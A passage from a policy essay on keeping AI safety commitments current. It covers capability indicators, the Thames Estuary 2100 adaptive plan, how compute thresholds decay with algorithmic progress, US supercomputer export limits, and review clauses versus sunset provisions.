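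But a test can become too imprecise just when a commitment depends on its result. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind its original time horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported that within weeks METR had estimated the horizon of a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. If a commitment had called for a review at 24 hours, that interval would have been too wide to show whether the review was due.

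Harder tests are expensive. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. Even then, the horizon estimates would depend on how the evaluator times the humans. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error in the timing as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the latest rate of progress, a trigger set at a particular horizon could therefore go off more than four months too early or too late.

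Developers can also influence an indicator by choosing easier tests, putting little effort into getting the best performance from a model, stopping measurement, or redefining the indicator. Anthropic revised its test for automated research in April 2026 and again in July, when it specified that AI progress at a constant or slowing rate would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. The company said it wanted to detect progress that feeds on itself, and it admitted that the threshold had been hard to define. That reason may well be sound, but a company that can rewrite the test while its models are approaching the threshold has a good deal of control over whether they cross it.

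A company can also keep control by withholding evidence. When METR assessed how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where redactions affected them, but readers could not check the figures. An indicator is more useful as a trigger if an outside body can measure it, or at least see the full measurement and announce the result.

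### The Thames Estuary plan

Flood planners in London have combined indicators with scheduled reviews since 2012, when the UK government approved the Thames Estuary 2100 plan. The city's defences against tidal surges include the Thames Barrier and 350 kilometres of walls and embankments. Nobody knows how much the sea will rise by 2100. The planners assumed a rise of 90 centimetres but designed the plan to be adaptable to as much as 2.7 metres.

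This approach is called adaptive pathways planning. Planners set out a sequence of actions instead of committing to one design for the century. They keep several options open for the later actions and work out when they must choose between those options. They monitor conditions and move the decision dates earlier or later in response.

The Environment Agency, which runs the plan, monitors ten indicators: sea level, peak surges, peak river flows, the condition of the defences, the operation of the barriers, development, erosion, habitat, land use planning and public attitudes to flooding (Environment Agency, *Thames Estuary 2100*, 2021). The agency uses sea level to help decide when to raise the walls, and the number of people and homes at risk to help decide whether an area still has the right level of protection. It reviews the indicators every five years and updates the whole plan every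 ten (Environment Agency, *Taking an adaptive approach*).

The first check, in 2016, led to no changes. The sea at Southend had risen by about 4.5 millimetres a year between 1999 and 2014, slightly faster than the plan projected, and the agency judged this to be within the expected range. The agency also found that it had no data on waves, no results on land use planning and no accurate measurement of the habitat between high and low tide. Until it had better information, it kept the plan's cautious estimate that it would have to replace 1,200 hectares of habitat.

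By 2021, monitoring showed that sea level rise had accelerated over recent decades and that climate change was making the defences deteriorate faster. The Environment Agency published its first full revision in April 2023, and *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists the changes. The agency moved the deadline for upgrading defences upstream of the Barrier from 2065 to 2050. It also moved the deadline for choosing what will replace or improve the Barrier from 2050 to 2040, so that the new system can be working by 2070. Two options had originally looked best, but the costs and benefits of all the options were now closer, so the agency kept every option open. It also corrected the projected loss of habitat from 1,200 hectares to 598.

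Some of the changes had more to do with how long the work would take than with the sea. Downstream of the Barrier, the deadline for upgrades stayed at 2040, but the agency raised its estimate of the planning time from five years to between 10 and 15. Planning therefore has to start between 2025 and 2030 instead of in 2035. The agency would have missed this if it had reviewed only sea level.

The new dates may change. In August 2026, the Environment Agency added a summary of its 15-year monitoring review to the plan's main web page, *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023). Later that month, the Russian news agency RIA Novosti's *Новую плотину через Темзу придется построить на 20 лет раньше* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Britain would have to build a new barrier 20 years early because of climate change.

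Like the plan, AI developers can schedule a smaller check between full reviews and work backwards from the date when a defence has to be ready, but they cannot copy the plan's intervals. At 4.5 millimetres a year, the sea rises a little over two centimetres of the 90 in the plan during the five years between checks. A quantity that doubles every 3.6 months grows about 100,000-fold in that time. The agency's measurements also don't affect the sea, whereas AI companies train their models on the kinds of task that benchmarks contain.

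### Combining the three

A sensible commitment sets a deadline for the next full review and lets events and indicators bring the review forward. Nobody should be able to postpone it by claiming that nothing has happened, because the review is partly meant to check that claim. Anthropic has dates for its Risk Reports and commissions a roughly yearly outside review of whether it followed its procedures, but its policy sets no date for re-examining the thresholds.

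A commitment that depends on fast-moving capabilities could reasonably start with a short check every three months and a full review at least once a year. In the short check, reviewers would compare the latest evidence with the list of assumptions to see whether any looks doubtful. They would not repeat every test, because repeating them all made Anthropic's three-month schedule a burden.

As in Srivastava's scheme for expiring evidence, an event should normally reopen only the assumptions it affects. These partial reviews should not change the date of the next full review. Otherwise, a developer could keep delaying the full review by holding partial ones.

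An indicator has to give the developer enough warning to respond. If a safeguard takes r months to build and the indicator doubles every d months, the review should start when the indicator reaches the level of concern divided by 2^(r/d). For a safeguard that takes six months to build and an indicator that doubles every 3.6 months, that is a little under a third of the level. Allowing for a measurement error of 2.3 times lowers it to about a seventh. Such an early trigger will cause some unnecessary reviews, which is acceptable if the indicator only starts a review but would be much harder to defend if the same value automatically stopped a release.

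Drafters also need to say what happens if the measurement is missing. A review should start when every new model passes a test, or when an evaluator can't see the evidence, just as it would after a high reading. Otherwise, a developer could avoid a review by letting its tests go out of date.

Finally, someone other than the developer's management should be able to call a review. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company alongside its board, has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report. Drafters could give a similar body the power to reopen the commitment itself, which would help when a change is not among the listed events and has not shown up in the indicators.

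## Compute thresholds: how they go out of date and how to update them

A compute threshold is a measured indicator that legislators have fixed in law. Drafters can estimate how quickly it will go out of date, which depends on how fast developers learn to do more with the same amount of computation. Published estimates of that improvement mostly range from twofold to sixtyfold a year.

### Why lawmakers chose training compute

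Lawmakers wanted a test they could apply before anyone knew what a model could do. A developer sets the size of a training run in advance by choosing how many parameters the model will have and how many tokens (short pieces of text) it will learn from. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimates training compute by multiplying those two numbers together and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^24 operations, so its developer knows before training starts that it will stay below the EU's threshold of 10^25.

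An inspector can also check the total by counting chips and the hours they ran. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, a thousand A100s would take about a year to reach 10^25 operations.

Compute also predicts performance. As training compute grows, a model's errors in predicting text fall along a fairly smooth curve, which researchers call a scaling law. Particular abilities improve less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic, and that performance then jumped at around 2 × 10^22 operations. Such jumps make a compute threshold more attractive because nobody can list in advance the abilities a larger model will have.

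The 10^26 threshold was meant to be temporary. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Secretary of Commerce to define within 90 days which models had to be reported to the government, and applied 10^26 only until then (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*). No known model had exceeded the threshold by the end of 2024, and President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office. California's legislators used the same number in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and used it again in SB 53 after the order was revoked.

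EU negotiators settled on a training-compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023. Only four models in the best public database had passed it by the end of that year.

### How fast a threshold decays

Suppose that a capability takes C operations of training today, and that algorithms become g times more efficient each year. After one year the same capability takes C/g operations, after two years C/g², and after t years

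C(t) = C / g^t

The threshold hasn't changed, so it is now g^t times too high for the capability its drafters had in mind. It becomes ten times too high after ln 10 / ln g years.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), a study of whether AI research could come to accelerate itself, gives the latest published estimate of g. Its central rate is 0.92 log points a year, so g is about 2.5. At that rate, a capability that took 10^25 operations in December 2023 would take about 6 × 10^23 in December 2026, almost exactly what the older nine-month doubling time implies.

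Tadepalli's average is not quite the estimate a drafter needs, however. Half its weight goes to the decline in computation needed to run a model at a fixed score, because running costs determine how many automated researchers a company could afford. The other half goes to three estimates of training efficiency, which on their own average slightly less than a doubling each year.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho directly estimates how fast the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls, including compute for post-training, the work developers do on a model after its main training run. Ho's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold, though he says his guess might change from day to day. The table applies these rates to a capability that took 10^25 operations at the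 start.

| Efficiency gain per year | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Threshold ten times too high after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times (Epoch AI, low end) | 5 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 3.3 years |
| 2.5 times (Tadepalli) | 4 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^23 | 2.5 years |
| 10 times (Epoch AI, best guess) | 10^24 | 10^23 | 10^22 | 1 year |
| 50 times (Epoch AI, high end) | 2 × 10^23 | 4 × 10^21 | 8 × 10^19 | 7 months |

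The bottom row is hard to believe. An A100 at full speed performs 8 × 10^19 operations in about three days, and no developer is known to have matched the best models of 2023 with so little compute. Even 10^22 operations would take one such chip only a year. Ho also notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 and did far better on a test of general knowledge, which suggests a lower rate of gain, between two- and fivefold a year.

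Some estimates are higher still. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* considers only models that reached a capability level with less compute than any earlier model, and averages the trends using subjective weights. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models and gets estimates from 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10, but its authors consider this method quite unreliable. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and took roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that one month gives a gain of more than 200 million times a year.

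The estimates also differ in what they count as progress. Ho thinks much of the gain comes from better training data, including data that larger models generate, and only part from better algorithms. Whatever the source, someone drafting a threshold mainly needs to know the least compute a developer could use to reach the capability, since that determines whether the developer could stay under the threshold. The higher estimates come closer to measuring this, but they are noisier. A drafter could reasonably plan for a g between 2.5 and 10 and expect to correct it.

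Also, g is unlikely to stay constant. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared older and newer ways of training language models and found that the benefit of the newer ones grows with the size of the training run. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as its predecessor at 10^15 operations and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. At the scale of 2023's models, this change accounts for 72% of the measured gain on a logarithmic scale. Part of the measured progress may therefore come from applying a few old inventions to ever larger runs, and g could fall if training runs stopped growing. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, so the results for larger runs are extrapolated.

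If the compute needed to train a dangerous model keeps falling for long enough, no compute threshold will help. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that developers will eventually be able to train such models on small clusters that nobody monitors, and perhaps on a single consumer chip. Lowering the threshold works only while regulators can still detect the training runs it would newly cover.

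### More models over the same line

Spending has the opposite effect. The training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed a fixed compute threshold. They first projected the total compute that developers will devote to AI. Past data suggested that it would grow 6.3 times a year, and an outside forecast suggested 3.4. They gave the forecast three times the weight of the past data and arrived at 4.1. They then assumed that 40% of this compute would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after that. They divided the training compute among models of different sizes by following the pattern of 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the year's largest used around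 90% of training compute. They ran this calculation a thousand times with varying assumptions. The table gives the median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Models counted | 2024 | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25, total by end of year | 23 (18–27) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26, total by end of year | 0 | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27, total by end of year | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |
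| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new that year | 31 (23–39) | 15 (6–29) | 15 (7–35) |

The counts are more likely to be too low than too high, because the underlying database leaves out models that few people cite or use. They also include models that the EU's rules may not cover, such as image generators and models never offered in Europe.

In the last row, Kumar and Manning define the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. The number of models it captures stays almost level from 2025, which would make a regulator's workload much easier to plan. But the contrast with the fixed thresholds is smaller than it looks in the table, because their counts are cumulative and the relative threshold's count includes only new releases. If only new releases are counted for both, the medians imply about 22 models above 10^25 in 2025 and 48 in 2028, compared with about 15 each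 year for the relative threshold.

Much of that steadiness also comes from the forecasting method. It assumes that developers will keep dividing compute in the same proportions around the largest run, in which case the number of models near the top can hardly change. The actual count was 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021 and 11 in 2023. These all fall within the forecasting model's 90% intervals, but this is a weak test because the researchers fitted it to data from those years.

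### What the count leaves out

Fine-tuning, which is further training on selected material, is one way to add ability after the main training run using little compute. Heim and Koessler advised regulators in 2024 to ignore it, partly because it usually took about 1% of the compute of the main run. The EU's legislators instead chose, in a recital to the AI Act, to count the compute used for everything that enhances a model before release, including fine-tuning and generating artificial training data.

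That 1% was a key assumption, and it seems to hold less well now. GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on scaling up post-training on a smaller model, according to a September 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Few developers publish how much compute they use for post-training, so outsiders can't tell how far the shift toward it has gone.

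Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's answers, further weakens training compute as a measure. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the compute. Developers normally count only the compute used to train the small model and leave out what was used to train the larger one. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators assume a saving of up to tenfold when one model builds on another in this way. They would also add fine-tuning compute to the total under the US order once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute.

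Computation spent on each answer doesn't count towards the total either. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that, within limits, using 100 to 1,000 times more of it can make up for about 100 times less training computation. Computation per answer is harder to regulate because the customer often decides how long a model spends on an answer. At best, a threshold could refer to the maximum computation the developer allows per answer.

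### The EU's power to change its figure

The European Commission can change the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, without new legislation. Article 51 lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that might justify a change, and also lets the Commission add benchmarks and other indicators. It doesn't specify whether to raise or lower the threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, but more efficient hardware brings more developers above it, which could be a reason to raise it.

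Political pressure has mostly been to raise the threshold. In July 2025, Bertuzzi (2025), a reporter for the regulatory news service MLex, wrote that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported revising it and letting developers rebut the presumption that their model poses a systemic risk. The Commission planned to brief national governments that September, and preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law.

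By April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one and dozens more models were about to cross the threshold (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). EU legislators amended the Act that year (European Parliament, *AI Act* timeline, 2025), but the current text of Article 51 still sets the threshold at 10^25, so the Commission appears not to have used its power to change it. The threshold began to matter more on August 2, 2026, when the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, and three weeks later the office sent developers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

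A burden on local firms is a compliance cost, not evidence that the reasons for the threshold have eroded. The Commission would have a better argument for raising the threshold if several years of evaluations had found nothing dangerous in models between 10^25 and, say, 10^26. Developers above the threshold already have to evaluate their models, so this evidence should be accumulating.

### Compute as a first filter

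Few defenders of compute thresholds want them to determine which safeguards a developer must adopt. Heim and Koessler would use compute to decide which developers must notify the authorities and test their models, and would base safeguards on the test results. They would allow some precautions to depend on compute alone, as long as regulators can lift them when they prove unnecessary.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that the alternatives are worse. Without a filter, every start-up would have to pay for evaluations of models that almost certainly can't do anything dangerous. A filter based on the number of users would apply only after release, which is too late to prevent harm. The article proposes a threshold just above the best models that evaluators have already examined. If the next generation also turns out to be harmless, regulators would raise the threshold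 again.

Critics reply that compute is a poor measure of danger. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked whether the law should regulate models by their cost and number of computations or evaluate a system's "actual risks". Pistillo and Villalobos quote the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who warns that a threshold encourages developers to optimise models to stay under it without making them less dangerous. The computer scientist Sara Hooker objects that thresholds miss any improvement that doesn't add to training compute.

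The best evidence on whether training compute predicts a model's capability is mixed. Mertens and colleagues studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Training compute explained 80 to 90% of the best-performing models' performance on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, but only 32% of the variation across all 809 models. Among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th. The compute that major developers needed to reach one modest score fell fiftyfold in under two and a half years.

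Compute therefore predicts where a new ability will first appear better than it predicts which smaller models will have it later. The critics are right about smaller models, but the case for a first filter still holds, because the filter is meant to find new abilities early. Transformer explicitly leaves aside what to do once dangerous abilities reach smaller models. The evidence about the frontier is also ageing. It stops before GPT-5, which outperformed a model with more training compute. If that became common, a filter set just above the largest known training run would miss some of the models it was meant to catch.

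### The US limits on computer exports

American officials have managed a threshold on computing power before. From the early 1990s, they restricted exports of powerful computers based on speed, measured in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. They feared that foreign governments would use the machines to design nuclear weapons or break codes, and they chose speed as a measurable proxy for that danger. Officials chose FLOP thresholds as a proxy for danger too, although these count the total operations in a training run rather than a machine's speed.

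In 1993 the Clinton administration raised its definition of a supercomputer from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS. From January 1996 it sorted countries into four tiers. The third tier included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. Companies needed a licence to sell computers faster than 2,000 MTOPS to military customers in that tier, or faster than 7,000 MTOPS to civilian customers. The table shows how the military limit changed. The administration merged it with the civilian limit in August 2000.

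| Announced | Limit for military customers in the third tier (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit did not change for almost four years, then rose five times in the next two and a half. Overall, it increased 95-fold as ordinary commercial machines kept exceeding it.

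After learning that American computers had reached Russian nuclear weapons laboratories, Congress used the defence authorisation act for 1998 to require exporters to notify the government before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to the third tier. A president who wanted to raise that level first had to send Congress a report on whether comparable machines were available from other countries, their potential military uses and how those uses would affect national security. The change could take effect only 180 days after the report. Congress cut this wait to 60 days in 2000.

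In September 1998 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that the government had relied heavily on a Stanford University study to set the 1996 limits. The study concluded that computers below a certain speed had become too widespread to control. The auditors found that it lacked the evidence for this conclusion and had not assessed what countries of concern could do with the computers. The government had not made its own assessment of the threat either. In August 2002 the auditors found that the president's report on the increase to 190,000 MTOPS did not cover all the significant military uses or their effect on national security, although Congress had required such justifications by law five years earlier.

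The measure itself had also stopped working. In December 2000 the auditors called MTOPS outdated and the control system ineffective, because a buyer could link together many machines that were each below the limit. The government raised the limit twice more before it replaced the measure in April 2006, after the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls, had agreed on a new one. The new measure, "adjusted peak performance", counts high-precision calculations per second and gives extra weight to the vector processors typical of supercomputers.

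The increases may well have been right, because a limit on machines that anyone can buy elsewhere protects nobody and costs the exporter sales. But the published reasons dealt mainly with what was on the market, so nobody outside the government could tell whether the danger had also changed. A European or Californian official who raised a compute threshold only because too many models had crossed it would make the same mistake of leaving out the danger. Distillation and longer thinking, like the linked machines, produce a capability without adding to the official count, and raising or lowering the threshold will not fix that fault in the measure.

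### Fixed, scheduled, relative and combined thresholds

A drafter can leave a compute threshold fixed, change it on a schedule, tie it to the largest training run, or combine it with other measures.

| Type | What it keeps steady | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | The legal text | Drifts away from the capability and captures more models each year |
| Scheduled | The capability or the number of models, if the forecast is right | Errors in the forecast compound |
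| Relative to the largest run | The number of models, roughly | Frees older capabilities from oversight, whether or not they are dangerous |
| Combined with other measures | The link to danger, if the tests are good | Slower and more expensive to apply |

A fixed compute threshold helps developers plan. It can last for a few years if someone reviews it, though Ho's best guess is that within a year it will be ten times too high for its original purpose.

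The drafter of a schedule has to decide whether the threshold should track a fixed capability or the largest training runs. If it tracks a capability that took 10^25 operations, it would fall to about 6 × 10^23 after three years at Tadepalli's rate. If it tracks the largest training runs, which grow fivefold a year, it would rise to about 1.3 × 10^27, roughly 2,000 times higher. The forecast can also be wrong. If the schedule assumes that g is 2.5 and the true value is 10, the threshold will be 64 times too high after three years, so the agency in charge should reset the rate at least once a year.

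A relative threshold can be set without a forecast, but only if someone knows the size of the largest training run, which companies increasingly keep secret. One unusually large run would also raise the threshold for everyone. The larger problem is that the threshold rises while the compute needed for any given capability falls. At the rates above, the ratio between them grows more than twelvefold each year. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would soon fall below the threshold, even though the existence of larger models would not make it less dangerous. Kumar and Manning raise the same concern about their own proposal.

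Thresholds can combine compute with other measures to capture what compute alone misses. SB 1047's threshold would have required both 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million, which narrows the rule to rich developers. Heim and Koessler suggest pairing compute with the number of users, to catch the most widely used models, or with tests of capability. An earlier draft of SB 1047 covered any model trained with enough compute that it could be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. That wording adjusts for algorithmic progress without scheduled updates. But developers can't always predict benchmark results before training, and the benchmarks of 2024 soon become too easy to distinguish between models.

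Regulators can't use a single compute threshold both to find new dangers and to keep track of known ones, so a drafter who wants both could write two rules. The first would require evaluations of every model trained with nearly as much compute as the largest run examined so far, or more. Its threshold would rise as evaluators cleared each generation. The second would cover any model, of any size, that matches the test results of a model already found to be dangerous. Testing every small model would be impractical, so this rule would still need a compute threshold to decide which models to test. Regulators would set that threshold well below the smallest amount of compute known to have produced the dangerous ability, and lower it whenever somebody produced the ability with less.

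## Choosing between a review clause and an expiry date

Drafters also have to decide what happens to a commitment if nobody reviews it, or if a review leads to no decision. In either case, a review clause leaves the commitment in force, while an expiry date ends it, even if both call for the same review by the same people on the same day.

Legislatures and company boards are busy and often don't act, so review clauses tend to preserve rules whose reasons have eroded, while expiry dates tend to end rules whose reasons still hold. Neither provision is unusual. Gersen (2007) writes in *Temporary Legislation* that an "overwhelming portion" of the laws Congress enacts limit their own duration.

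### What a review clause has to name

A workable review clause specifies who will do the review, by when, what question they will answer, what data they will use, and what happens if the review doesn't take place.

The department that wrote a rule usually also reviews it, so it has an interest in the result. *Are regulations achieving their objectives?* (Gibson and Kenche, 2023) compares the review systems of the UK, Canada, Australia, the United States and the EU. Several of these governments let the department write the review and have an independent body grade it, because an outside reviewer would still depend on the department for data. AI developers could likewise have an independent body grade their reviews of their own policies.

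Deadlines are harder to set for AI than for most regulation. Governments typically allow five years, and the European Commission's guidelines recommend at least three full years of data before an evaluation. Gibson and Kenche warn that a premature evaluation may be worse than none, because it uses up resources and forestalls a better-informed one. AI commitments need review sooner than that, and some of their assumptions can be checked quickly. Testing whether attackers can now get past a classifier in a week takes about a week, while establishing whether a rule has reduced harm may take years. A clause can therefore set a short deadline for checking assumptions and a longer one for measuring effects.

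The decision to keep a rule should depend on its future costs and benefits. Gibson and Kenche point out that this is a separate question from whether the rule has been worth its cost, because firms have already paid to adapt. A developer that has built its classifiers would save only the running costs by removing them, so a rule that wasn't worth its cost in 2025 might still be worth keeping in 2027.

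EU legislators often don't make clear what a review must involve. The European Court of Auditors found clauses asking for a "review", a "review of all elements" or a "report on the implementation and impact", with no agreed definition of any of them (*Ex-post review of EU legislation*, 2018). One law required an evaluation after three years, and another required only an implementation report after ten.

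Reviewers also need data that someone has already collected. Of 34 recent EU laws the auditors examined, nine did not require member states to monitor the law's effects. In two-thirds of the completed reviews they checked, the reviewers acknowledged gaps or other limitations in the data. For AI, most of the relevant data belongs to the developers, so if a review clause doesn't give the reviewer access to it, the reviewer may have to rely on the developers' public statements.

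### How often reviews happen, and what follows

The auditors' sample came from four Commission departments and covered reviews due between 2013 and 2016. Of the 34 recent laws, 32 had a review clause. But the Commission finished 69 of 85 reviews late, by just over a year on average, and seldom explained why. Some of the delay came from member states that were slow to apply the law or report on it.

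Most of the finished reviews were clear about what should happen next, but getting legislators to respond was harder. Within six months of publication, the European Parliament had put only 17 of 77 reports on a committee's agenda, and the Council, which represents national governments, had discussed 27. The auditors acknowledge that legislators may have used some of the others later.

One ignored review concerned car emissions. In November 2013 the Commission acknowledged that its laboratory test might not represent real driving, so cars could exceed the legal limits on the road. Two months later it published an impact assessment for new emissions rules that did not consider this warning. The Dieselgate scandal, over diesel cars built to cheat the test, broke in September 2015. Nobody can know whether a better test would have exposed the cheating earlier, but the Commission had already documented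 a reason to look for one.

British ministers have a legal duty to review most regulations with significant effects on business within five years. Gibson and Kenche report that departments have completed fewer than 40% of these reviews on time since 2018, and that nothing happens to a department that ignores the duty. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Regulator criticises Government departments for failing to hold post-implementation reviews*, the environment department had missed or been late with 49 of its 56 required reviews, and the other seven were not yet due.

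Publicity has helped somewhat. The Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC), which scrutinizes British regulation, began tracking overdue reviews by department in 2025. By December the total had fallen from more than 80 to 47, and the environment department had cut its backlog from ten to one. But the total was still 47 in May 2026, according to the RPC's *Progress stalls on post-implementation reviews* (2026), because new reviews had become overdue as fast as departments finished old ones. The energy department had missed two successive deadlines that it had set itself.

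Australia completes close to 100% of its required reviews. Its government publishes a list of those outstanding, and the prime minister's office follows up with the ministers responsible. Australia also requires far fewer reviews, mainly for rules with a substantial or widespread effect on the economy, so the comparison overstates its advantage. Still, Gibson and Kenche conclude that support from the top of government matters more than a legal duty, and the British figures are consistent with that.

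A finished review may not lead to any change. About a third of completed British reviews recommend revising the regulation, according to RPC's *Lack of government action could be leaving ineffective or out-of-date regulation* (2024), although some of these propose extending a rule that has worked. RPC's *From review to reform* (2026) describes many cases in which good evidence supported a change but no department acted. The committee wants every recommendation for change to have an owner, an action plan, a timetable and a way to track progress.

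Officials can also decide first and review afterwards. In February 2021 the British government decided to raise the charge for plastic bags from 5p to 10p and extend it to small shops. It completed its review of the 5p charge three months later, and the Regulatory Policy Committee rated the review not fit for purpose. An AI company could likewise loosen a safeguard and then publish a study of whether to loosen it. A review clause should therefore require the company to publish the review before it makes the decision.

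### What sunsets have done

In the late 1970s, 35 American state legislatures passed sunset laws, under which agencies would close unless the legislature renewed them. In a typical review, legislative staff or state auditors study the agency and recommend renewing it, renewing it with changes, merging it or closing it. The usual cycle is four to twelve years, according to the Mercatus Center, a research centre that has studied state regulation.

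Romano (2014), in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*, judges the studies of state sunset laws to be favourable on balance. States closed some minor agencies and improved how others were run. By 1990 enthusiasm had faded because the reviews took so much time, especially in states with part-time legislators, but more than 20 states still have some form of sunset review. Romano acknowledges that the research is limited and mostly qualitative. It shows that sunsets can prompt useful reviews, but not how often they ended something worth keeping.

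An expiry date can also have no effect. Congress created the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, as a temporary agency in 1974 and renewed it repeatedly. Its authorization expired in 2013, but Congress kept funding it for years without renewing the authorization.

Surveillance law shows the uses and limits of renewal votes. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act weeks after the September 11 attacks in 2001 and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. It kept expiry dates on the other two and extended both provisions several times up to 2011 without major changes. One of them, section 215, let investigators obtain business records, and the National Security Agency was using it to collect records of millions of Americans' phone calls.

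The public learned of the bulk collection in 2013, when the former contractor Edward Snowden leaked classified documents. The provisions next came up for renewal in June 2015. They lapsed for a day before Congress restored them in a law that ended the bulk collection. They lapsed again in March 2020, when the two chambers couldn't agree on terms, and Congress has not restored them since. By contrast, Congress renewed section 702, which lets the government collect foreigners' communications with the help of American companies, in 2012, 2018 and 2024.

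The expiry date gave critics of the phone records programme a vote that the government couldn't avoid. But it had also forced votes in 2006 and 2011, when the public and many legislators didn't know how the agency was using the law. An expiry date forces a decision but doesn't provide the evidence for it, so it needs the same list of questions and the same access to data as a review clause.

A legislature can also set more expiry dates than it can handle. In September 2022 the British government proposed that all the EU law it had kept after Brexit should expire by the end of 2023 unless ministers chose to save it. The government had counted about 2,400 laws when it set the date, but later found that there were nearly 4,000 to review. In May 2023, after opposition in Parliament, it replaced the general expiry with a list of about 600 laws to revoke, nearly all of them defunct or duplicates.

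### Romano, Coffee and the timing of a renewal vote

The main scholarly dispute about sunset clauses concerns American financial law. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals, and the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010 after the financial crisis. Romano argues that legislators in a crisis have to act before anyone understands its causes, and often pass ready-made proposals designed for other problems. These laws are then hard to correct, because a repeal has to get through both chambers and past the president. Congress took eight years, for example, to exempt the smallest companies from a costly audit requirement in Sarbanes-Oxley.

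Romano would therefore have such laws expire after five or six years, when legislators know more. The statute would set the criteria for judging it, such as whether banks had become safer and whether small businesses paid more for credit. A panel of outside experts, appointed by Congress and the president, would recommend renewal, revision or repeal. If the responsible committees didn't act on the recommendation within a set time, it would automatically go to the full chamber for a vote. Romano and the ecologist Simon Levin restated the case in *Sunsetting as an adaptive strategy* (2021).

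John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, thinks the renewal vote would come at the worst possible time. In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), Coffee argues that investors are numerous, scattered and badly organised, while banks are few and well funded. A crisis briefly reverses the balance because the public is angry and politicians can gain by leading it. Once attention moves on, the industry regains its advantage and the rules weaken, a pattern Coffee calls the "Regulatory Sine Curve". Coffee adds that lawmakers and agencies usually fix real flaws in laws passed after a crisis fairly soon, even without an expiry date.

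Romano replies that unions, public pension funds and plaintiffs' lawyers lobby hard on the other side, and that businesses often disagree with each other, as large and small companies did over Sarbanes-Oxley. A renewal debate would take place in public hearings, which are harder for one group to dominate than the technical work of an agency. Romano also finds Coffee inconsistent for claiming both that industry dominates the agencies and that the agencies correct bad rules.

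The last objection is weaker than it looks because both of Coffee's claims can be true. An industry that lobbies against any rule that costs it money will get rid of some useless rules along with some useful ones. Romano's point about public hearings is stronger, because a public vote at least shows who let a rule expire.

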